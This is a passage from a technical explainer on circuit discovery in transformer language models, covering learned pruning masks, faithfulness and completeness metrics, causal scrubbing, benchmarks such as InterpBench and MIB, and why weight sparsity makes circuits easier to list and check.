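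In the case of A and B, suppose the loss between the extremes is (1 − m_A)(1 − m_B). Both switches start at 1. Each edge is unnecessary while the other is on, so the penalty λ pushes both switches down. If λ is 0.3 and they fall together, they reach a balance at 0.7, but it is unstable. If B is slightly lower than A, the loss pushes A back up while the penalty keeps pushing B down, and training ends with A on and B off. A small difference in the starting values can therefore decide which edge ends up in the circuit. Gradient descent also only finds a good mask near its path, which may not be the best one.

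### From weights to edges

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used masks to find out what information about grammar BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, encodes. Researchers usually test this by training a small extra network, called a probe, on the model's activations, but the probe may learn the task by itself. Cao and colleagues instead kept BERT's weights fixed and learned which ones to set to zero, using hard concrete switches and a simple classifier at the output. A switch could control one weight, one neuron or a whole matrix.

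With one switch per neuron, this method labelled parts of speech with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a probe. It scored 86.9 on identifying which words depend on which, compared with the probe's 76.7, and 87.9 on finding names, compared with the probe's 84.8. With only 72 switches, one per matrix, its accuracy was still high on the first two tasks.

They then repeated the search on a BERT with random weights, as a control. The scores fell to 71.5, 39.8 and 30.8, so most of the performance came from what BERT had learned. But 71.5% is still high for an untrained network, and slightly above the probe's 69.2%. On the other two tasks, the method scored far lower than the probe for finding names (30.8 against 53.3) but only slightly lower for word dependencies (39.8 against 42.8). Cao and colleagues write that it does much worse than the probe on both, which would make it the more trustworthy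 test.

Conmy and colleagues adapted this method to compare it with ACDC. They dropped the classifier, used values from corrupted prompts instead of zeros, and ran the search with 32 values of λ, from 0.01 to 250. Because the masks applied to nodes, they counted every edge between two surviving nodes as part of the circuit. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, the adapted method did much worse than ACDC.

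Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al.) puts the switches on edges instead. Each edge delivers a mixture of its clean and corrupted values, and training minimises the KL divergence from the full model. Every node needs its own version of the residual stream, because the edges into it have their own switches. The model must therefore store all earlier outputs separately and sum them again for each node, which takes more memory.

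Edge Pruning sets a target for the share of edges to remove instead of using a fixed λ. The target rises steadily during training, and the penalty for missing it adjusts automatically. It was difficult to remove enough edges with edge switches alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each node a switch that cuts all its outgoing edges. At the end, they round the switches to 0 or 1, choosing the cut-off so that the share of parts kept equals the average value of the switches before rounding.

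Edge Pruning was tested on GPT-2 small with four tasks: year ranges, pronouns, and two versions of IOI. On the IOI version with one sentence pattern, it did about as well as ACDC and EAP in larger circuits and slightly better in small ones. On the version with 30 patterns, it matched ACDC's best circuits with 1.2% of the edges instead of 3.2%. The table compares all three methods on this harder version when each removes about 96.6% of the edges.

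| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Picking one of the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than chance here. Edge Pruning's running time barely increases with more examples because it always trains for 3,000 steps of 32 examples each. The comparison favours Edge Pruning because it trains on the KL divergence, the measure reported in the table, which EAP can't use. But Bhaskar and colleagues tested on separate examples, and Edge Pruning's circuits also performed better on the tasks' own metrics. The comparison does not include EAP-IG.

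Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs, as ACDC had done with the same zero ablation.

The largest test was on CodeLlama-13B, which had to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True". Bhaskar and colleagues searched for one circuit using a prompt with an instruction and another using a prompt with three worked examples. The first circuit had 1,041 edges and was 79.25% accurate, and the second had 1,464 edges and was 87.25% accurate. Both were within three percentage points of the full model. The circuits shared 653 edges, about 1,700 times as many as expected by chance, and these edges alone were 72.5% accurate with the instruction and 68.25% accurate with the examples. This suggests that the model uses some of the same mechanisms for both prompts. However, despite the similar accuracy, each circuit gave the same answer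 as the full model only about 90% of the time. Each search ran for about 35 hours on 32 H100 processors, and the team managed to interpret only a small region of one circuit.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small from 12 random starts to see how much the result depends on chance. The circuits had nearly the same size and faithfulness every time, but not the same edges. For most pairs of circuits, 50–70% of the edges that appeared in at least one of the two appeared in both. If the two circuits are the same size, 18–33% of each one's edges are missing from the other. Redundant edges like A and B would produce this pattern, and Bhaskar and colleagues also suspect redundancy.

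Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They removed single edges from the circuit and from the full model and compared the effects. Edges that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, but removing some edges had no effect in the model and a small effect in the circuit, perhaps because the mask had removed their backups.

### Masks on single neurons

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied masks to much smaller units. They trained small transformers on Python code, keeping most weights at exactly zero, then looked for the circuit that performs each of 20 simple tasks. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

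Their nodes are single MLP neurons, single coordinates of a head's queries, keys and values, and single coordinates of the residual stream at each point where a block of the model reads or writes. In a typical model with eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide, there are 65,536 read and write nodes alone. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes, so choosing the nodes also fixes the edges. The algorithm has eight steps:

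1. Put a switch on every node. Use the same switches for all prompts and token positions.
2. Give each switch a parameter τ, starting near 0.1 with a little random noise. After every training step, clamp τ to the range from −1 to 1.
3. Run the model with a node on if its τ is positive. If a node is off, hold it at its mean activation over the pretraining data.
4. Compute the cross-entropy on the task (the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the right token) and add a penalty proportional to the number of nodes on.
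5. Compute gradients as if each switch were a sigmoid instead of a step, and update every τ with AdamW, a standard optimiser.
6. After training, search for the number of nodes at which the task loss equals a target, usually 0.15. The search is by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible sizes.
7. Adjust the final logits by a fitted scale and shift.
8. Repeat the whole search with other settings for the penalty, the learning rate, the noise and so on. An automatic tuner called CARBS chooses the settings, in 32 rounds of eight runs, for every combination of model and task.

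The clamp keeps each switch away from values far from zero, where the sigmoid is nearly flat and the switch would get almost no gradient. With the default settings, the sigmoid's slope at −1 or 1 is still about four-fifths of its slope at 0. Nodes that are off therefore still get a gradient and can be turned back on, whereas ACDC removes edges permanently.

A loss of 0.15 means the circuit gives the right token a probability of about 86%. The adjustment in step 7 can lower the loss without adding any nodes. If there are two possible tokens and the circuit gives the right one a logit 1 higher than the other, its loss is 0.31, and doubling the logits reduces this to 0.13. Gao and colleagues added the step because pruning often left circuits badly calibrated, and they say it is unclear whether the step is justified in general.

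They use means instead of patching in values from a partner prompt because patching can miss nodes that the task requires. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them never changes the name, and the search would miss the nodes that copy it. In early experiments, patching made it easier to get good scores but gave unsatisfying circuits. Mean ablation forces the circuit to include anything the task requires that varies across the pretraining data.

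At every target loss tested, learned masks gave much smaller circuits than choosing the nodes with the highest attribution scores. This baseline used plain gradient attribution, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain against a better method such as EAP-IG. Gao and colleagues also tried hard concrete switches but could not get better results than with their own method, even though its gradients are biased.

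The algorithm often leaves in a few nodes that make almost no difference, which the researchers then remove by hand. The 256 runs for each task and model take a lot of compute, and the first rounds of tuning usually give poor circuits. The objective also rewards right answers instead of agreement with the full model, so a mask could in principle contain a route that the model does not use. Still, in weight-sparse models the method leads to circuits small enough to draw in full, including one with 12 nodes and nine edges for closing strings.

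### One policy for many tasks

Each of these methods starts from scratch on every new task. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a single small network, called a policy, to prune GPT-2 small on twelve tasks, four variants each of IOI, year ranges and Python documentation. The policy learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries sequences of actions and repeats those that earn more reward.

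For each task, EAP-IG first selects 3,000 candidate edges. The policy receives each edge's score, layer and type, and the current faithfulness of the circuit. It can then cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every remaining edge out of one component, or stop. Khadka measures faithfulness as f = 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge removed. The reward for an action is the change it makes to

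(1 − k/3000) − 5 · max(0, target − f),

where k is the number of edges left. Cutting 30 edges earns 0.01, but the policy loses more than that if f falls more than 0.002 further below the target. When the policy cuts several edges at once, it scores the remaining ones again after each choice, so it can learn not to remove two edges that back each other up.

Khadka then froze the policy and applied it to seven new tasks, including pronouns, acronyms and simple logic. It found circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges, and 80 more rounds of training on each task reduced them to between 290 and 700. On nine of ten tasks, the policy's circuits were at least as faithful as circuits made from the same number of top-scoring edges. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept were not among those top-scoring edges, and deleting them reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten tasks, so the scores had ranked some useful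 edges too low.

ACDC still found smaller circuits on nine of the ten tasks, as in these examples (faithfulness in brackets):

| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG, greedy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 edges (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Year ranges | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (0.93) | 3,000 (0.90) | 290 (0.92) |
| Country's capital | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

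The comparison is a little unfair to the policy, because Khadka chose the smallest ACDC circuit that reached 0.9, while the policy had a higher target and was more faithful on seven of the ten tasks. Comparing the number of model runs is unfair to ACDC. The policy takes about 2,500 runs to find a circuit, against 3,400 to 20,000 for ACDC, but that figure leaves out training. The original training took about 600,000 runs, and the extra training used for the new tasks added about 40,000 per task. For now, the policy mainly shows that a pruning strategy can transfer between tasks.

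### Cost, unit size and joint effects

The methods differ in how much of the circuit they consider when they judge a part.

| Method | Unit | Cost per task | State of the other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Edges between heads and MLPs | Thousands of runs | Earlier removals stay in place |
| EAP and EAP-IG | Same edges | A few passes per prompt pair | All on |
| Edge Pruning | Same edges | 3,000 training steps | All switches change together |
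| Gao and colleagues | Single neurons and channels | 256 training runs | All switches change together |
| Khadka | 3,000 preselected edges | About 2,500 runs, plus training | Earlier removals stay in place |

Masks over edges describe a circuit more precisely than masks over nodes, but the number of edges grows much faster than the number of nodes as the units get smaller. GPT-2 small has about 630 million edges when the units are neurons. Gao and colleagues mask nodes because the computation is simpler, although they would prefer to prune edges. Masking nodes loses less precision in their sparse models than in a dense one, where 100 kept nodes that write to the residual stream and 100 later ones that read from it may have 10,000 edges between them to explain.

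*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* learns masks over units of different sizes, and Disco-GP learns masks over both edges and individual weights.

Learning a mask takes less computation if attribution first discards most of the graph and the mask chooses from the rest. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest this for Edge Pruning, and *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines the two methods this way. However, attribution may discard edges like A and B, whose importance appears only when both are missing. Khadka's preselection had a related problem with induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence. A faithful circuit for induction required about 16,000 candidate edges, more than the policy could handle, so he left the task out.

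Learned masks also leave choices to the researcher. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the result of any of these methods depends on the threshold, metric, direction of patching, sparsity penalty and data, yet researchers usually report one fixed circuit. With masks, the result varies with the random start too, as Edge Pruning's 12 runs showed.

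## How is a circuit tested?

A search can return many different circuits, so researchers test a circuit after finding it. Most tests build on three criteria from *Interpretability in the Wild*. A circuit should be faithful, complete (it contains everything the model uses for the task), and minimal (it contains nothing unnecessary).

### Three formulas and an example

Let m(S) be the average score on a task, such as the logit difference, when the parts in the set S run normally and the rest are ablated. Let N be the whole model, C the circuit, and ∅ the empty circuit, in which everything is ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define faithfulness as

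f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

A circuit gets 1 if it scores the same as the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

A simple test of completeness ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, written N∖C. The share of the behaviour that remains is

r(C) = (m(N∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

which should be close to 0. For minimality, researchers remove each part v from the circuit in turn and measure the change:

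δ(v) = |m(C) − m(C∖{v})|.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) takes the absolute change on each prompt before averaging, so that increases and decreases don't cancel out.

Suppose four heads affect a model's choice between two names. The main head adds 3 to the logit difference, a helper head adds 2, and a negative head subtracts 1. A backup head adds nothing while the main head works, but adds 3 when the main head is ablated. The rest of the model adds 1 whether or not the heads are ablated. The logit difference is therefore 3 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 5 for the full model and 1 for the empty circuit, in which all four heads are ablated.

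| Heads in the circuit | Circuit's score | f | Model's score without the circuit | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Main, helper | 6 | 1.25 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Main, helper, negative | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| All four | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit with the main and helper heads gets 1.25 because it lacks the head that works against the right name. A score above 1 means the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the model does, which is a mismatch, just as a score of 0.75 would be.

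Adding the negative head makes the circuit perfectly faithful. But the circuit is incomplete, because the model still scores 4 without those three heads, as the backup head takes over. Adding the backup head fixes this, but the circuit then fails the minimality test, because removing either the backup head or the main head alone changes nothing.

*Interpretability in the Wild* deals with this by allowing other parts to be removed first. With the backup head gone, removing the main head lowers the score by 3, so the main head belongs in the circuit. The same idea gives a stricter test of completeness: m(C∖K) should be close to m(N∖K) for every subset K of the circuit. If K is the main head, the three-head circuit scores 2 and the model scores 5, which shows that the circuit is missing the backup head. However, the number of subsets doubles with each part added to the circuit. Hanna and colleagues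 point out that testing even random subsets takes a lot of computation, and that it is unclear how to choose them sensibly.

### How the test changes the score

In its original test, the 26-head IOI circuit retained 87% of the logit difference. That test replaced the outputs of whole heads with means and accounted for the token positions where each head was supposed to matter. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got very different results, including scores above 100%.

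| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Insert values from other prompts instead of means | Lower, though the difference was significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at every token position instead of those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |
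| Average the percentages for single prompts instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

The first result is the most worrying because it comes from the test that best matches the original claim. The IOI circuit was described in terms of edges and token positions, and testing it that way gives it a higher score than the full model.

The last row is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. On the single prompts it recovers 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. If the model's own difference on a prompt is close to zero, the percentage can be enormous, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands. Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely between prompts, so a circuit that matches the model on average may not match it on many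 individual sentences. (These percentages also don't subtract the empty circuit's score. In the four-head example, the empty circuit would get 20%.)

The results for two other published circuits also depended on how they were tested. The circuit for Python documentation did much better with means than with values from other prompts when the test ablated edges. The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy was 0% when the rest of the model received values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and much higher with means. The researchers who found this circuit were trying to locate where the model recalls the sport and did not claim to have the whole circuit, so the result doesn't refute them.

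Miller and colleagues also explain why ACDC failed to recover the circuits of two compiled transformers when it used values from corrupted inputs. One of these models computes the proportion of letters so far that are "x". In this model, an edge from the input to an attention head carries only the position of each letter. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the edge's values with those from another input preserves this information, while zero ablation destroys it. The circuit treated as correct included the edge because it had been defined using zero ablation. After Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits to match the ablation and made all the methods work on edges, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

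The ablation method partly defines the task being tested. In the IOI case, replacing activations with zeros tests for a circuit that works out that the next word should be a name and then chooses the name. Replacing them with their means over similar sentences tests only for the second step, because all of those sentences need a name next. Miller and colleagues think some choices about how to ablate have a right answer, such as ablating edges to test a circuit described as edges. But a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing the ablation, metric and prompts that produced it.

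### Causal scrubbing

The formulas so far don't test the researcher's explanation of what each part of a circuit does, so a circuit could be perfectly faithful even if that explanation is wrong. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests the explanation by turning it into a prediction about which activations can be swapped without changing the model's behaviour.

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain head passes on only whether the subject is singular or plural. The head's output on "The keys on the cabinet" should then be interchangeable with its output on "The dogs near the tree", since both subjects are plural. The method makes such a swap for every part of the circuit, choosing prompts on which the part should carry the same information. Parts that the researcher claims are irrelevant get their values from randomly chosen prompts. If the model then does much worse, some part of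 the explanation is wrong. For instance, the head might also pass on which noun is the subject.

This test is stricter than mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues also used for their weight-sparse models. Mean ablation leaves the values inside the circuit untouched, so it can't test what they represent. It also fixes each part outside the circuit at its mean, which may be unusually harmless. Suppose part P outputs 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, part Q outputs 2 and −2, and the model predicts "are" if the sum is positive. A researcher claims that P is the whole circuit. With equal numbers of singular and plural sentences, Q's mean is 0, so a circuit of P alone gets every answer right. With random values for Q, it gets half of them wrong, because Q outweighs P whenever they disagree. The average score for the right verb falls from 3 to 1 in both tests, so the difference shows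 up only in a measure such as accuracy.

Li and Janson might object that giving Q random values inserts misleading information. This objection matters if the claim is only that P is enough to do the task, but it is a weak defence of the claim that Q is irrelevant, because misleading values in an irrelevant part should not hurt performance.

Causal scrubbing has two main drawbacks. First, a vague explanation passes the test easily. If the researcher claims that a head carries everything about the prompt, the test can only replace the head's output with the same head's output on the same prompt, which changes nothing. Second, the method can take a lot of computation, because it treats every path from input to output separately. GPT-2 small has almost 10¹⁷ such paths at the level of heads and MLPs, even if each head is counted as having only one input. Miller and colleagues left causal scrubbing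 out of their experiments for this reason. Redwood Research applied the method to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether parentheses are balanced.

### Comparing a circuit with a known one

When a task already has a published circuit, the easiest test is to count how many parts a new circuit shares with it. Hanna and colleagues found that this can be misleading. EAP's circuits shared many nodes with those found by hand, but some of EAP's circuits were unfaithful.

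They also compared circuits for different tasks by running each circuit on the other's task. They measured overlap as the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in either. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, mainly because circuits with almost no overlap failed on each other's tasks and circuits with high overlap succeeded. Moderate overlap was much less informative. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a category had an overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The circuits for two versions of the year-range task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

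Overlap between two circuits is the same in both directions but faithfulness isn't, so neither measure can replace the other. The category circuit was larger, which probably helped it on other tasks. Which parts the circuits share also matters, as EAP's failure on subject–verb agreement showed.

The published circuit may also be wrong, so researchers build models whose circuits they know. Conmy and colleagues used two transformers compiled by a tool called Tracr in their tests. Unlike trained models, Tracr models have mostly zero weights and activations and no superposition, so a search method might do well on them and fail on a trained model, or the reverse.

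Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made the test more realistic by training transformers to follow known circuits. They built 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. They assigned each step of the program to a head or MLP in the transformer. During training, they replaced the value of a step in the program with its value on another input, made the same swap in the transformer, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also swapped the values of unassigned parts of the transformer and penalised any change in its output. Without this second penalty, the unassigned parts can also affect the output.

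On 16 of these models, ACDC clearly did better than masks on nodes. Earlier comparisons of the two using hand-made circuits had been inconclusive. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly. These models have more natural weights than Tracr's, but each performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition. Success on them is therefore only limited evidence that a method would work on a large language model.

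### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Shi and colleagues turned the three criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. For equivalence, the circuit should score higher than the full model on half the prompts, within a margin of ten percentage points. For independence, the model's scores without the circuit should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores. For minimality, they add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of the path's edges. An edge in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it doesn't have a clearly larger effect than removing an edge from a random path.

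| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year ranges | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for IOI and year ranges, failed every test. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the year-range circuit could be removed without reducing its faithfulness. The circuits that did better came from much smaller transformers. A pass in the first two columns is weak evidence, because it means only that the test found no significant difference. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

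They then compared each circuit with random ones. The IOI and year-range circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Even a random circuit this large can easily miss an essential edge. If a task needs 50 particular edges, and each has a 90% chance of being included independently, all 50 will be present only about 0.5% of the time. The result shows that the published circuits are far better than chance, even though they failed the stricter tests.

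When ablation used values from partner prompts, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating only the IOI or year-range circuit. This effect disappeared with zeros instead. Something similar can happen in the four-head example, where ablating every head leaves a score of 1, but ablating all except the negative head leaves 0. Shi and colleagues conclude that a large drop after ablating a circuit isn't enough to show that the circuit is good.

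### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB scores search methods on four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method provides circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and the benchmark summarises their faithfulness in two numbers. If C_k is the circuit with a share k of the edges, these are

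CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' performance is from the model's in either direction, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, and CPR for finding the parts that help it do the task well.

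EAP-IG did best overall in the original comparison. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from three teams that tried to improve on it. The table shows IOI scores for two models. "Ensemble", a method by Mondorf and colleagues, averages the scores from three attribution methods and from an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores.

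| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |

A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over all sizes, the ensemble's circuits preferred the right name about two and a half times as strongly as GPT-2 small did, relative to the empty circuit. The same circuits can't also have a CMD of 0.03, because CMD is their average distance from 1, which must be at least 1.43. The two numbers in the bottom row must therefore come from different sets of circuits, one chosen for each measure.

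The best CMD scores on IOI leave little room for improvement, but other tasks are harder. On the more difficult science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, plain EAP had the best score in the shared task's comparison, 0.18. On the colour questions in the same model, Nikankin and colleagues' method scored 0.45 and plain EAP scored 0.09. The ensemble was tested on only three combinations of model and task, so its lead may not extend to larger models.

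The scores also depend little on how well small circuits perform. The benchmark measures faithfulness at a few sizes and joins the points with straight lines. A method whose circuits have zero faithfulness until they contain half the edges gets 0.5 for the first half and 0.25 for the line from there to the full model, for a total of 0.75, the same as random circuits get in GPT-2 small. A method whose circuits fail completely below 1% of the edges and are perfect from there on would get less than 0.01, even though circuits below 1% are the ones a person might hope to read.

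The benchmark tests circuits with an ablation that inserts values from partner prompts, so it also favours methods that use the same ablation to search for circuits. As Mueller and colleagues expected, circuits found with this ablation scored better than those found with means or optimal constants.

They also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, using a technique inspired by InterpBench, and measured how well each circuit-finding method separated the circuit's edges from the rest. Random guessing would score 0.5. EAP-IG, which did best on the other measures, scored 0.71, slightly below plain EAP's 0.73. A variant that averages gradients along a path between activations instead of input embeddings scored 0.81. Real patching scored only 0.28, perhaps partly because it is so slow that the team ran it on fewer examples.

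### Can several circuits pass?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether these criteria lead to a single explanation, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In this network, 85 circuits got every answer right on their own. Méloux and colleagues then tried to explain each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent explanations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

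They also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like each one when they swapped activations. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. This test is stronger than checking the answers alone, but it still didn't single out one algorithm or one location.

The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute more functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

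Some of this variety comes from a permissive test. The researchers counted a circuit as perfect if it gave the right answers by itself, and didn't check what happened when they ablated it. Hanna and colleagues expect circuits that are both faithful and complete to be nearly unique. In the four-head example, three circuits have a faithfulness of 1 (all four heads, all but the main head, and all but the backup head), but only the one with all four heads is also complete. Choosing the smallest circuit is less convincing, because needing one more neuron doesn't make an explanation obviously wrong. Nobody has shown that language models have the same problem to the same degree, since enumerating their circuits is impossible. But 12 runs of Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small gave equally faithful circuits with different edges, which suggests that the problem doesn't disappear in real models.

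### What a circuit that passes can claim

Each test supports a narrower claim than "this is how the model does the task".

| Result | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness close to 1 | These parts are enough for the behaviour, on these prompts and with this ablation | The circuit may differ from the model on single prompts, or use a route that the model doesn't |
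| Behaviour disappears when the circuit is ablated | The model has no working substitute for the whole circuit | The circuit may include unnecessary parts, or the ablation may have done damage of its own |
| Every part passes the minimality test | Each part affects the circuit's output | A different circuit may work equally well |
| More faithful than random circuits | The search found parts that matter for this task | The circuit may still be incomplete or larger than necessary |
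| Passes causal scrubbing | The claimed information accounts for the behaviour on this data | A different explanation may pass too |
| Search method recovers known circuits | The method works on models built in that way | Ordinary trained models may be different |

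## Why should a sparser graph make circuits easier to list and check?

Circuits are hard to find and test partly because nearly every part of a dense model connects to nearly every other. A sparser graph should have fewer paths to list and fewer combinations of edges to test. A researcher can also be sure that an edge does nothing if its weight is exactly zero. These advantages help more with checking a circuit than with finding one.

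### Listing the routes into a node

Suppose every node in a network takes input from d nodes in the layer before it, and a researcher wants to know everything that can influence one node. That node has d direct inputs, d² routes that go back two layers, and d^L routes that go back L layers. For four layers, that is about 1.8 × 10¹³ routes if d is 2,048, and 256 if d is 4. In a transformer, a node can also read from layers further back. If each node takes d inputs from every earlier layer, the count rises from 256 to 500 when d is 4, and barely changes when d is 2,048.

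Counting routes exaggerates the difference, because routes share edges. The 18 trillion routes use about 12.6 million edges, and the 256 routes use at most 340 edges. A computer doesn't have to list the routes, since a single backward pass adds up the effects along all of them, which makes EAP fast. But someone who wants to explain the neuron has to look at the edges, and 340 is few enough for a person to read.

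Sparsity helps less with testing every possible circuit. A graph with E edges has 2^E subsets of edges, so even 41 edges give 2.2 trillion candidates, which would take 25 days to test at a million per second. Testing them all is practical only for a very small graph, such as a circuit that a search has already found. The string-closing circuit in a weight-sparse model has nine edges and therefore 512 subsets, so it is easy to run the strictest test of completeness, which tries every subset of the circuit. That test is impossible for a circuit of 1,000 edges.

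### Pairs of edges

Testing edges one at a time is enough only if their effects are additive. When two edges can compensate for each other's removal, or their effects cancel out, the researcher has to test them as a pair.

A set of E edges contains E(E − 1)/2 pairs. A dense neuron that reads from 2,048 channels of the residual stream and writes to all of them has 4,096 edges, or about 8.4 million pairs. Gao and colleagues describe four components in a weight-sparse model that have 41 edges in total, or 820 pairs. Four components in a dense model of the same width would have 16,384 edges, or 134 million pairs. The advantage shrinks on harder tasks, and the components of another of their circuits have 1,500 edges, or 1.1 million pairs.

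Testing pairs of edges can also miss some that matter. If three edges carry the same information, removing any two changes nothing. A computer can test all 10,660 triples of the 41 edges, but the dense neuron's 4,096 edges form about 11 billion triples.

Cancellation also occurs in trained models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) trains a one-layer transformer and a transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLP using features that are rarely active. One feature is active mainly on line breaks in code. The token's position in the text affects this feature both directly and through the attention heads, and the two contributions nearly cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by 0.993 on average. The direct weights from position are the feature's largest positive incoming weights, so anyone who read only those would wrongly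 conclude that the feature depends on position.

These counts assume a fixed graph, but limiting the number of weights also affects what the network learns. Suppose ten neurons need the same concept. If the network stores it in one channel, it needs 11 weights, one to write the concept and ten to read it. If it spreads the concept over eight channels, it needs 8 + 80 = 88 weights. Gao and colleagues expect a model with few weights to avoid spreading concepts this way, which would make each channel easier to interpret and reduce the number of edges.

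### Missing edges and weak edges

A connection with a weight of exactly zero passes nothing on, because any value multiplied by zero is zero. This holds even on inputs that nobody has tested.

Weak edges take more work to check because their effects can add up. Suppose a neuron receives 2,048 inputs of size 1 through weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and one more through a weight of 1. The small contributions typically add up to about 0.45 in either direction if their signs are random, but to about 20 if their signs agree, far more than the large weight contributes. Removing any one small edge changes the sum by 0.01 in both cases, so a researcher who wants to discard the weak edges must show that they are negligible together. The neuron's inputs can also change sign, so the contributions may cancel on one example and add up on another.

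A zero weight rules out only a direct connection between two nodes, and one can still influence the other through a third. Rescaling the residual stream also means that a large value in one channel can shrink the others without any edge between them. A search still has to determine which of the existing edges matter. The circuit for closing strings uses nine of the 41 edges, and only an experiment can show that the other 32 don't matter.

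### Interference weights

Weak edges would remain a problem in dense models even if researchers found perfect features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain why in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note they describe as very preliminary. In superposition, any connection to one feature is also a weak connection to the features that overlap with that feature. They call these unintended connections interference weights.

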